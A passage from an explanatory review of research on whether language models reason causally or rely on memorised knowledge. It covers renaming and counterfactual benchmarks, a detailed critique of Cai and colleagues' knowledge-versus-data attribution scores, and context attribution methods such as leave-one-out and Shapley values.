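The largest drops in accuracy, on CRASS and e-CARE, are the least informative. Questions in these datasets supply no probabilities or causal graph, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder. An invented question of this type, "The glass fell on the tiles. What happened to the glass?", becomes "The X1 fell on the X2. What happened to the X1?" Nobody can tell whether X1 broke without knowing what it was, so accuracy should fall however well a model reasons.

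The CLadder questions contain the numbers needed for an answer, which makes the fall of about 7 points more interesting. However, the renaming also damaged the grammar. One question gives the probability of a ringing alarm as 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. After the renaming, the final wording is "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave the correct "yes" with certainty before the change and "no" with a probability of 55% after it. In another printed example, the outcome is X3 until the final sentence, where the question is about X2.

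Yu and Zhou give two reasons to think clumsy wording is not the main cause. Renaming made no difference on association questions or on a set of CLadder questions that had used made-up words from the start. But the small models' accuracy could not have fallen much on either set. They scored only 50.8% on the association questions before renaming, which is close to guessing, and those that still varied their answers were also near chance on the made-up words.

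The differences between topics are better evidence. Renaming lowered accuracy by 21 points on questions about vaccines and by 12 on questions about smoking, but raised it by 9 on questions about water. Bad grammar alone would not produce these differences, so familiar words were probably helping the models with well-known subjects.

Yu and Zhou conclude that these models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone, but they limit this claim to models given no extra training or examples. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out their working. After seeing five sample questions with answers, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the renamed intervention questions right, compared with 64.0% on the original questions without samples. At least one of the models could therefore do much better without the familiar names than it did at first.

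### Inventing people, places and dates

A more natural-looking change replaces the real things in a text with invented ones while keeping it readable. For example, a passage might say that Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969 and Apollo 17 in 1972, followed by a question about how many years passed between the two landings. The altered version says that Velmora 6 landed in 1974 and Velmora 13 in 1979. The answer changes from three to five, but the method is still to subtract the earlier year from the later one.

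*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a large test. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with 12 questions about each article and ten fictitious versions of it. Rules kept events in order, totals consistent with their parts, and lifespans plausible. Fifteen people checked the material, and almost half of the question-and-answer pairs drafted by an AI model needed correction. The questions involve arithmetic, dates and general inference and are not specifically about causes, so the results are only indirect evidence about causal reasoning.

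All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy over all question types, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. This 3.4-point fall means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious articles.

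Tighidet and colleagues checked whether the models ignored the document and recalled the real answer. Depending on the model, between 1.0% and 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious articles matched the answer for the real article. This is evidence against the simplest form of the parrot hypothesis, but it is weaker than it seems, because an article about the Velmora programme contains little to bring Apollo's dates to mind. The count also can't detect a model that recalled the answer when given the real article but had to work it out when given the fictitious one.

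Another possible explanation is that strange names make a text harder to follow. Six of the nine models did significantly worse even when they only had to find an answer stated in the text, so part of the fall is not due to multi-step reasoning. But only three models did significantly worse on the reasoning questions that had the same answer in both versions, although the articles were just as unfamiliar. If difficult reading explained the whole fall, we would expect a clearer fall on those questions too, unless they happened to be easier.

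Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell as the replaced share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. A half-altered article about Apollo might have the right astronauts but the wrong years, so the text contradicts facts the model has memorised, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. In this test, such conflicts lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar content alone.

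### Contradicting a known fact

Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) created such conflicts on purpose in *DisentQA*. They changed "Ukraine" to "Brazil" in a passage about a country that borders Belarus and Romania, then asked which country borders both. The correct answer according to the altered passage is Brazil. An 11-billion-parameter model trained in the usual way answered 79.3% of questions correctly with the original passages and 66.8% with altered ones.

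Training the model on altered passages and on passages that didn't contain the answer removed most of the problem. The model then scored 85.0% on the altered test, and its score on the original test fell by about one point. Aharoni and colleagues also trained a version to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. On altered passages the two answers matched only 18% of the time, so the model had largely learned to separate the two sources.

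In that test, the model could copy the answer from the passage. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to accept a false premise and combine it with something true. One example asks which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To give the expected answer, Italy, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

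In their main test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Before each question, they were given a sentence to assume was true. The table shows one example of each kind and the approximate accuracy of the models without extra training. Guessing would give 50%.

| Relation to what the model knows | Assumption | Does one cause the other? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Excessive rain, damage to infrastructure | 90–100% |
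| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Excessive rain, better health for Timmy | 60–75% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Excessive rain, cactus growth | Near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with it | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Excessive rain, flooding | High; GPT-5 nearly 100% |

Models that ignored the assumption could still do well in the top and bottom rows, so the middle two rows matter most. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to combine new premises with stored knowledge and often fall back on the latter.

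The prompt's wording may also explain some of the wrong answers. The prompt asks whether one event "logically" causes another given the assumption, and one version also invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context. A careful person might reasonably doubt that Timmy's vegetables make rain a cause of good health, or that a larger desert means more cacti, but these doubts would be marked as failures to reason.

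Keeping to a true belief can also be right. We want a model to reject the claim that smoking prevents lung cancer when someone asks whether to start smoking, but to accept the premise when a novelist asks it to imagine a world where the claim is true. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training commercial models to be factual and safe may encourage them to stick to stored facts. A fair test has to make clear whether a false statement is a supposition or a claim. The word "assume" does this to some extent, but explicitly asking for the answer in the imagined world would do it better.

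To exclude the effects of commercial training, Yamin and colleagues trained small models on an artificial set of facts. When they then taught these models to use false premises, the models made the opposite mistake and applied a premise even where it was irrelevant. But when the training included examples with false premises from the start, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. The experiment used chains of only two facts, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from how models learn rather than from an inherent limit of their design.

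Researchers can also make the probabilities in a question contradict common sense, for example by having smoking lower the rate of cancer. CLadder includes a version with such questions and another that uses nonsense words. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh tested models on both, alongside the ordinary questions, in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*. The comparison is useful because memorised knowledge cannot help with nonsense words and suggests the wrong answer when the story contradicts common sense.

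### Using texts newer than the training data

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. One remedy is to write questions about events after the training data ended. A question for a model trained in 2023 might be, "According to this article from March 2024, why did the factory close?"

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* used this method to distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge, from "level-2" reasoning, which deduces new knowledge. Its benchmark, CausalProbe 2024, consists of questions about BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. Claude 3 Opus got 99% on COPA, an older benchmark, but 76% on the easier news questions and 69% on the harder ones. The other three models also did worse on the news questions. The paper concluded that models were limited to level-1 reasoning.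 *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites the result as a sign that high benchmark scores reflect memorisation.

The comparison can't support such a strong conclusion, because the old and new questions differ in more than age. The harder news questions include false causes invented to mislead. Scores also aren't always lower on newer benchmarks. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet, another benchmark in the comparison, than on the older e-CARE. So difficulty must explain some of the differences, and may explain most of them.

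The paper also used a statistical check to test whether the news questions were unfamiliar. The check measures the probability a model assigns to the least predictable words in a text. These words had higher probabilities in the news questions than in the older ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the news questions were new, but text a model has not seen should normally have lower probabilities. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

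*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) made a closer comparison using sentences from the conclusions of medical papers. Some sentences came from a collection that six of the seven models tested had trained on, and others were published after 2024. The models had to say whether each sentence states a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. For instance, the invented sentence "Coffee may reduce the risk of gout in older men" states a conditional cause because it says "may".

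The models trained on the collection were about equally accurate on seen and unseen sentences, differing by less than 1.5 percentage points. When given a sentence from their training data alongside paraphrases of it, they chose the original 24.8% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lacked causal understanding and that more exposure would not have produced it.

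However, these models scored between 17.5% and 25.1% on the classification task, where guessing would give 25%. A model that can't do the task at all won't do it better on familiar sentences. The models were also small and older, such as Pythia and GPT-J, and a sentence that appears only once in the training data is rarely memorised. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite research that found reliable recall takes 100 or more appearances. Their results appear to disagree with CausalProbe's because the CausalProbe study compared questions of unequal difficulty, while theirs tested models that were mostly guessing.

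### Testing the knowledge and the inference separately

A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know a fact or because it fails to use it. To distinguish the two, a researcher can ask about the fact on its own. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) does this with questions about clinical trials. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds treated with a cream had healed by day 14, and the model is asked whether it follows that the cream speeds up healing. It doesn't follow, because nobody knows how many wounds would have healed without the cream. The companion question asks whether it is true that, without a comparison group, the result doesn't prove the cream effective.

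Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the companion questions and 25% on the main ones across four kinds of task. On the main questions of the causal task alone, they averaged 49%, and Gemini scored highest, at 77%. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it reliably.

The gap arises partly because the companion question mentions the missing comparison group, so the model only has to agree that there is a problem, whereas in the main question it has to identify the problem itself. Similarly, o4-mini did much worse on CausalPitfalls without hints. Failing to identify the problem is a weakness in practice, because a doctor who asks whether a treatment works will not usually point out the flaw in the evidence. But it doesn't show that the model can't apply the principle once it has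 identified the problem.

The marking may also be flawed. In the main task, a model must say whether a statement follows from the evidence, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning the evidence doesn't settle it. The right answer for the cream example is "neutral", and Jullien and colleagues treat it as correct when they discuss the example, but their template for generating these questions labels the answer "contradiction". If the marking followed the template, some correct answers counted as errors.

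Another of the four tasks has a similar problem. A patient with severe kidney disease is taking a dose of the diabetes drug metformin that is unsafe for her. The statement says the treatment should control her blood sugar and bring other benefits, and the expected answer is "contradiction". But an unsafe dose can still lower blood sugar, so "neutral" is at least defensible. The models averaged 4%, far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests they consistently interpreted the labels differently. Each task also had only ten examples, so a few debatable ones could change the result considerably.

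### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Models sometimes change their answers after an edit that shouldn't matter, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that a model is sensitive to what was edited. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

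They describe every edit as a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the thing of interest. As a remedy, they compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Let p be the original prompt, p′ the targeted edit, p″ the paraphrase, and d a measure of how far the probabilities of the answers move. For each prompt they calculate

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)

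and test whether the average is above zero. Using probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same, but the model has still reacted.

When applied to an earlier study that had found effects of patients' gender and writing style, the method produced significant results in only 5 of 120 tests. It did find gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects.

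A suitable baseline for a renaming test like Caliper would replace "smoking" with "tobacco use", which changes the words but leaves the model's knowledge just as useful. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 7-point fall on CLadder comes from losing familiar content and how much from strange wording.

Random changes of answer also lower accuracy more when it starts high. Suppose odd wording makes a model switch its answer to one yes-or-no question in ten, whether the answer was right or wrong. If the model began at 90%, its accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, a loss of 8 points. If it began at 62%, it would lose only about 2 points. A more accurate model can therefore lose more points than a less accurate one without relying more on memorised knowledge.

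Even a fall in accuracy that remains after all these checks shows only that the model depends on a cue. The model may use remembered facts to check its reasoning, or to shorten it on easy questions. People's accuracy also depends on content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people judge directions more accurately when someone is north of Chicago than when someone is north of a painting, although the geometry is identical. This could mean that people also match patterns, or that sensitivity to content is compatible with reasoning. Either way, the same sensitivity in a model isn't enough to show that it cannot reason.

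### Whether newer models depend less on familiar content

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to depend less on familiar names when a short problem states all the necessary information. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models on problems in which two causes share an effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same judgements whatever the content, while the judgements of smaller and older models varied much more. Step-by-step reasoning often made those judgements more stable.

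In Caliper, renaming lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on CLadder's intervention questions by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 6.7 for the larger models that answered immediately. About a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained no usable answer, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain. The strongest evidence comes from Causal Discovery Bench, where GPT-6 Astra identified all the direct causes among variables with random names. It could not have recalled those answers, so the parrot hypothesis is wrong if it means that models only recite causal facts.

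With longer texts about the real world, the improvement is less clear. In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of the same small model, one of which had been trained to reason step by step. The reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher on the real articles and 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones, so the gap between real and fictitious articles grew slightly. Giving another model more time to reason didn't close its gap either. GPT-5 still had trouble with false premises in the test by Yamin and colleagues, though the ambiguous questions make that result harder to interpret.

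These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026. The best model in MemoReason, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February. Its lower accuracy on invented articles is the most recent evidence here that familiar facts still help a capable model even when the prompt contains the relevant text.

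## The study that attributes causal accuracy to knowledge and data

Renaming the variables in a question shows how much a model depends on familiar names, but not whether it also uses the numbers in the prompt. Measuring both requires removing the names and the numbers separately and then together. Cai, Liu and Song (2023) did this in *Is Knowledge All Large Language Models Needed for Causal Reasoning?* and turned the results into attribution scores. They concluded that language models "principally require" knowledge for sound causal reasoning, and that numbers contribute much less.

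In the causal discovery task, a model receives a table of data, such as the heights of parents and their children, and lists the pairs of variables in which one causes the other. A later revision of the paper, retitled *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cites work from October 2025 but reports the same accuracies for the same old models. Those accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth examining because it can be applied to any model.

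### Four scores from four accuracies

The experiment has a two-by-two design. The variable names are either real or nonsense, and the numbers are either present or absent, so there are four versions of each prompt: both, names only, numbers only and neither. Cai and colleagues call the real names "knowledge" and the numbers "data". Each score is the difference between two accuracies:

- Conditional attribution of knowledge: CAK = A(both) − A(numbers only)
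- Conditional attribution of data: CAD = A(both) − A(names only)
- Marginal attribution of knowledge: MAK = A(names only) − A(neither)
- Marginal attribution of data: MAD = A(numbers only) − A(neither)

A CAK of 0.30 means real names raise accuracy by 30 percentage points when the numbers are already provided. MAK measures how much the names add when there are no numbers. A negative score means the input lowers accuracy.

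The paper writes these definitions with the do-operator. For a case i with names k, numbers d, task instructions c and other influences u, the first is

CAK = P(ŷ = y | do(k = k, d = d), c, u) − P(ŷ = y | do(k = ∅, d = d), c, u),

where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct one, and ∅ means that the experimenter has removed the input. The notation is accurate, since the experimenter does set the inputs from outside. But it makes the method look more elaborate than it is. Whoever writes the prompts controls the names and numbers completely, so no confounder needs adjusting for, and subtracting one accuracy from another is enough.

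A nonsense name removes the cue that would help the model retrieve what it has memorised, but leaves the memorised material in place, so "knowledge" is a loose label for what the experiment removes. As in Caliper, the change also makes the prompt stranger.

### How the experiment worked

Cai and colleagues used nine public datasets with accepted causal graphs. The graphs have between four and twelve variables, and the largest is for the Sachs data on proteins in immune cells. The other datasets cover subjects such as fuel consumption, concrete strength, share prices and the weather. The five models tested, all in use around the end of 2023, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and LLaMa2-13B.

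The wording of the prompt took some trial and error. Models asked to "provide" causal relationships often replied that they couldn't deduce causes from raw data, but they were more willing when asked to "suggest" some. This is a little awkward for a test of causal reasoning, because declining to infer causes from a table is sometimes correct.

Models also tended to follow the order of the columns, with the first variable causing the second, the second causing the third, and so on. To keep this tendency from favouring one answer, the researchers ran each version of the prompt with 15 random column orders. They replaced the real names with invented words such as "bryoto", "nienet" and "feouni", which have no natural sequence. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero.

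Accuracy here means the true discovery rate, the share of the true causal pairs that the model lists. If a graph has three arrows and the model lists two of them, the rate is 0.67, no matter how many false arrows it also lists.

The prompt allowed only a list of pairs as output, so the models could not work anything out in writing. They also could not run code, and had to find the structure by reading raw rows of numbers. LLaMa2-13B could take in only about 4,000 tokens, far too few for the 7,466 rows of the Sachs data. A statistician would do badly under these conditions too, so a low score on numerical data is weak evidence that a model could not have used the data with a calculator or more time.

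### The Galton data, worked through

The Galton dataset has 898 rows and four variables: father's height, mother's height, child's gender and child's height. The first three all affect the fourth, so the true graph has three arrows. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracies on this dataset and five others were as follows.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Both | Names only | Numbers only | Neither | CAK | CAD | MAK | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
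| Galton (heights) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| EcoSystem | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Cement | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
| Stock | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

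(Some scores differ by 0.01 from the differences between the rounded accuracies.)

In the Galton row, CAK is 1.00 − 0.42 = 0.58 and MAK is 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.60. Real names therefore raised accuracy by about 60 points with or without the numbers. CAD is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0, and MAD is 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02, so the numbers made almost no difference.

Of the two scores for numbers, the MAD is more informative, because an accuracy of 0.40 leaves plenty of room for improvement. With names alone, GPT-4 Turbo already found every arrow, so data could not raise its accuracy. A CAD of zero could therefore mean that the model ignored the numbers, or that it used them and they agreed with its answer from the names.

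The numbers could have provided that improvement. Parents' heights and a child's gender are roughly unrelated to one another, but each correlates with the child's height, and this kind of pattern determines the direction of the arrows. The PC algorithm, a standard method that looks for such patterns, found all three Galton arrows and no false ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the same kind of information when it saw the numbers under nonsense names, but on average 80% of the arrows it listed were false.

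Galton is unusual in this respect. Cai and colleagues ran three conventional algorithms on all nine datasets, and on the other eight none found more than half of the true arrows. On the Arrhythmia data, all three found none. A low score for numbers on these datasets may reflect the data as much as the language model. Judging how well a model uses data requires knowing what the data can reveal, which the four scores don't take into account.

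### Results across models

CAK was positive for every model on every dataset. Its average over the nine datasets ranged from 0.18 for LLaMa2-13B to 0.44 for Claude 2. The average CAD was between −0.06 and 0.03 for all five models, so adding numbers to real names had little overall effect on accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On the Sachs data, GPT-4 found 52% of the arrows when given only the names, but 34% when also given the numbers.

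Some datasets differ from the average. Including the numbers raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the EcoSystem data by 20 points, even though the model already had the variables' real names. On the Stock data, where the variables are companies such as Hang Seng Bank, the names helped very little, probably because few texts state which company's share price drives another's.

These findings fit those of Kıcıman and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 only the names. The two-by-two design added a direct comparison with the numbers, at least to the extent that those models could use them.

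### Reversing the causal order

A test in which names and numbers agree can't show which the model would follow if they disagreed. Cai and colleagues therefore rearranged the data so that the numbers supported the opposite causal order from the names. In the Galton case, the rearranged
data implied that a child's height affects the parents' heights. The researchers scored the models against both the original graph and the reversed one.

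GPT-4 Turbo kept answering according to the variable names. Its accuracy on the Galton data was 1.00 against the original graph and 0.13 against the reversed one. The figures were 0.95 and 0.23 on data about alcohol and health, and 0.58 and 0.06 on fuel consumption. It did slightly better against the reversed graph only on the Stock data, 0.25 to 0.19. For Galton, this helps to settle whether the model was using the numbers to check answers based on the names, which a CAD of zero left open. If it had been, contradictory numbers should have changed at least some of its answers.

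Relying on prior knowledge was not necessarily a mistake here, as with Yamin and colleagues' false premises. A person who saw a table in which children's heights seemed to determine their fathers' would suspect that someone had mixed up the column headings, and the prompt did not say that the headings were reliable.

A second test used artificial data about two variables at a time. The researchers generated numbers in which, for example, a child's height caused the father's height, and asked which variable was the cause. They added noise that did not follow a bell curve, which makes it possible to identify the cause from the numbers alone. If we fit a straight line to predict one variable from the other, the residuals (the gaps between the actual values and the line) are independent of the predictor only when the predictor is the cause. LiNGAM, an algorithm that exploits this, was right every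 time.

GPT-4 averaged 40% over the nine datasets and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 16%. A coin flip between the two directions would score 50%, and we would expect a score well below that from a model that follows names suggesting the wrong direction.

In another version, the prompt explained how LiNGAM works, but GPT-4 Turbo rose only to 21% and GPT-4 fell to 38%. Cai and colleagues report that the models fell short even with simplified instructions. However, the instructions printed in the revision can't identify the cause. The model is told to fit a line in each direction and check whether the residuals are correlated with the variable used for prediction. An ordinary least-squares fit always makes that correlation zero, whichever variable is the cause. LiNGAM relies on independence, a stricter condition that also excludes relationships correlation misses. A model that followed the instructions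 perfectly would find no difference between the directions, so this version of the test doesn't show whether the models could follow a statistical method.

### The identity and the interaction

The paper points out that the four scores always satisfy

MAD − MAK = CAD − CAK,

and presents this as a sign of internal consistency that "underscores the robustness" of the attribution model. But the equation follows from the definitions. On the left, the accuracy with neither input cancels:

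[A(numbers only) − A(neither)] − [A(names only) − A(neither)] = A(numbers only) − A(names only).

On the right, the accuracy with both inputs cancels:

[A(both) − A(names only)] − [A(both) − A(numbers only)] = A(numbers only) − A(names only).

The equation holds for any four numbers, even if the accuracies were random values such as 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Checking it can reveal an arithmetic error in a table, but can't provide evidence that the scores are robust, because no experimental result could violate the equation.

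A more useful quantity is the interaction, which measures whether names help more when numbers are present:

CAK − MAK = A(both) − A(numbers only) − A(names only) + A(neither).

If the interaction is zero, the effects of the two inputs add up. A positive value means that each input makes the other more useful, as when a name suggests which variables to compare and the numbers determine the answer. A negative value means that the inputs overlap, so having one reduces the need for the other. The interaction bears on the paper's question more directly than the identity does, because a model that combines knowledge with data should often show one.

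For GPT-4 Turbo on the Galton data, the interaction is 0.58 − 0.60 = −0.02, which is close to zero. On the Cement data it is 0.87 − 0.26 = 0.61, but all of this comes from the two versions with nonsense names, where accuracy was 0.12 with numbers and 0.73 without. With real names, accuracy was 0.99 whether or not the model had the numbers, so the large interaction should not be taken to mean that names become far more valuable once numbers accompany them.

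### A baseline that is not a floor

Cai and colleagues call the version with neither input "random guess" and use it to estimate the lowest accuracy to expect from a model without useful information. Its accuracy on the Cement data was 0.73, which would mean that GPT-4 Turbo found nearly three quarters of the causes of concrete strength from a list of meaningless words.

Random guessing would score much lower than 0.73. Nine variables form 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs, and eight of these are true causal pairs in the Cement graph. Listing eight pairs at random would find 8/72, or 11%, of the true ones on average. The accuracy of 0.12 on numerical data with nonsense variable names is therefore close to chance. Replacing 0.73 with 0.11 raises MAK from 0.26 to 0.88, changes MAD from −0.62 to 0.01, and removes the interaction.

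The standard deviation suggests that something went wrong in the scoring. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.73 can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.73 × 0.27), or about 0.44, and they reach that limit only if every score is 0 or 1. The paper reports 0.44, which matches 11 runs in which the model found all eight arrows and four in which it found none. Even a model that guessed that eight variables all affect the ninth would have only a one-in-nine chance of picking the right ninth variable.

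Another measure in the same paper contradicts these perfect runs. The structural Hamming distance counts the missing and false arrows in an answer, so a perfect graph has a distance of 0. For the same Cement runs, the paper reports a distance of 8 with no variation, which is what an empty answer would get against a graph with eight arrows.

The problem also extends beyond Cement. For GPT-4 on the Sachs data, the baseline figures imply that one run in 15 found all 20 arrows among the proteins without names or numbers, yet the Hamming distance was 20 in every run. The Galton baseline of 0.40 has the same all-or-nothing pattern, whereas guessing would give 3/12 = 0.25. Using 0.25 as the baseline would raise the Galton MAD from 0.02 to 0.17, although the names would still matter far more.

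CAK and CAD are safer because they don't use the baseline. The conclusion still holds that names mattered more than numbers for these models, since it depends only on comparing names alone with numbers alone. But the marginal scores and any interaction calculated from them are doubtful until someone checks the scoring.

### Uncertainty and false arrows

Even without the scoring problem, many of the scores are imprecise. In the Galton row, the standard deviation was 0.44 with numbers only and 0.49 with neither input. If we treat the 15 column orders as independent trials, the standard error of the MAD is √((0.44² + 0.49²)/15) = 0.17. The 95% interval is then about −0.3 to 0.4, so the reported 0.02 is consistent with the numbers either helping or hurting substantially. The CAK of 0.58 has an interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.8, well above zero.

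Both intervals are probably too narrow to apply beyond this one dataset. The 15 runs use the same variables, data and model but differ in column order, so they measure how much the order matters, not how the scores would change with another set of facts about families. For a claim about causal reasoning in general, the sample is closer to nine datasets, which were a mixed collection of public ones rather than a random sample of causal problems.

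The revision also includes a statistical test for whether the model uses the data, which gives p = 0.05 on the Sachs dataset. If the data made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 20. This is borderline evidence from one dataset. Separate tests on nine datasets would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if the data made no difference in any of them.

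The accuracy measure is another problem, because the true discovery rate ignores false arrows. A model that listed all 12 possible ordered pairs for the Galton variables would score a perfect 1.00. Some real answers included false arrows too, though less extremely. On the alcohol data, GPT-4 found every true arrow when it had both names and numbers, but 40% of the arrows it listed were false.

Cai and colleagues also report F1, which penalises false arrows, but they calculate the attribution scores from the true discovery rate alone. Using F1 instead can change the sign of a score. For GPT-4 Turbo on the Galton data, the average rates give an F1 of about 0.27 with numbers only and 0.40 with neither, so MAD would be −0.13.

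### What the scores explain

The paper's abstract presents the method as a way to make language models more interpretable. The scores measure the causal effect of removing one kind of input on a model's average accuracy on a task. This could help someone decide whether to give a model descriptive column headings, which was clearly worth doing for the models of 2023.

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo says that father's height affects child's height. A CAK of 0.58 over 15 runs and three arrows doesn't show why the model gave that answer. It may have retrieved a statement about heredity, reasoned that fathers are born before their children, or recognised a famous dataset from its headings. All three depend on the variable names, so they would produce the same score.

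The scores can also miss an influence because they measure changes in correctness, not changes in the answer. If numbers led a model to replace one true arrow with another, or one false arrow with another, its accuracy would stay the same and the CAD would be zero, even though the output had changed. The calculation also needs the correct graph, so nobody can apply it to a question whose answer is still unknown, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

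Cai and colleagues asked models to think step by step to see how they reached their answers. When the columns had nonsense names, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly linked them in the order they appeared. In one case, GPT-4 reversed the true arrow from "feouni" to "nienet" because "nienet" came first. The written reasoning usually moved from correlations to causes without checking whether a correlation disappeared when another variable was held fixed. Cai and colleagues rightly warn that such text doesn't prove that the model calculated any correlations. The dependence on column order is firmer evidence, because an experimenter can confirm it by moving the columns.

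The revision calls the altered prompts "interventional", whereas the first version called them "counterfactual". The new word suits the reported scores better, because they compare average accuracy under two settings of the prompt, which is a question on the second rung of the causal ladder. A counterfactual would concern one run: given that the model produced this answer to this prompt, what would it have answered had the names been nonsense and everything else, including any randomness, the same? At a temperature of zero, a researcher could come close to answering that by matching each run on the original prompt with a run on the altered prompt in the same column order and comparing the two lists arrow by arrow, but averaging over the orders discards this information.

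No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment on newer models, and its results probably don't carry over to them, because GPT-6 Astra did so well with randomly named variables in Causal Discovery Bench. The scores would also depend on the tools the model could use. A model that could run the PC algorithm would find all three Galton arrows from the numbers alone, and its MAD would rise sharply even if it were no better than GPT-4 Turbo at reading a table.

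## Attributing an answer by removing parts of the context

Cai and colleagues measure a model's average accuracy on a task. A person reading a single answer usually has a narrower question, such as which sentence on a web page led the model to say that a ferry stopped running in 2019. Context attribution methods remove parts of the prompt and measure how much less probable the same answer becomes, whether or not that answer is right.

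The experimenter first divides the context into sources, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. The model writes its answer once, and that wording stays fixed. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To measure the effect of deleting sources, the experimenter runs the model on the shortened context followed by the same answer and recalculates this probability.

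### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one source at a time. Source sᵢ gets the score

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ),

where Q is the question, C the context and R the answer. If deleting a sentence cuts the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A negative score means that the sentence was making the answer less probable. A context with n sources takes n + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion.

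Leave-one-out fails when the context repeats information. Suppose the web page gives the ferry's last year in its introduction and again in a timeline. The model answers "2019" with a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the two sentences is present, and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting only one sentence leaves the other, so the probability stays at 0.9 and both sentences score 0, even though deleting both would lower the probability to 0.1.

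### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for repetition by averaging each source's contribution over every order in which the sources can be added to an empty context. The order matters because a source's contribution depends on which sources are already there. In the ferry example, which has two orders, the introduction's sentence raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 when it is added first, a contribution of 0.8, and adds nothing when it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, and so is that of the timeline's sentence. The two values add up to 0.8, the total effect of the context.

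The general formula, as Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give it, is

φ(sᵢ) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {sᵢ}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S of the other sources. Here v(S) is the probability of the answer when the context contains only S, and the first fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before sᵢ. An exact calculation needs a run for every subset, which for 98 sentences means 2⁹⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁹. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders at random.

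Averaging also hides whether sentences affect the answer individually or only together. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt with one sentence saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" has a probability of 0.9 with both sentences and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever sentence is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.8, so averaging over both orders again gives each sentence 0.4.

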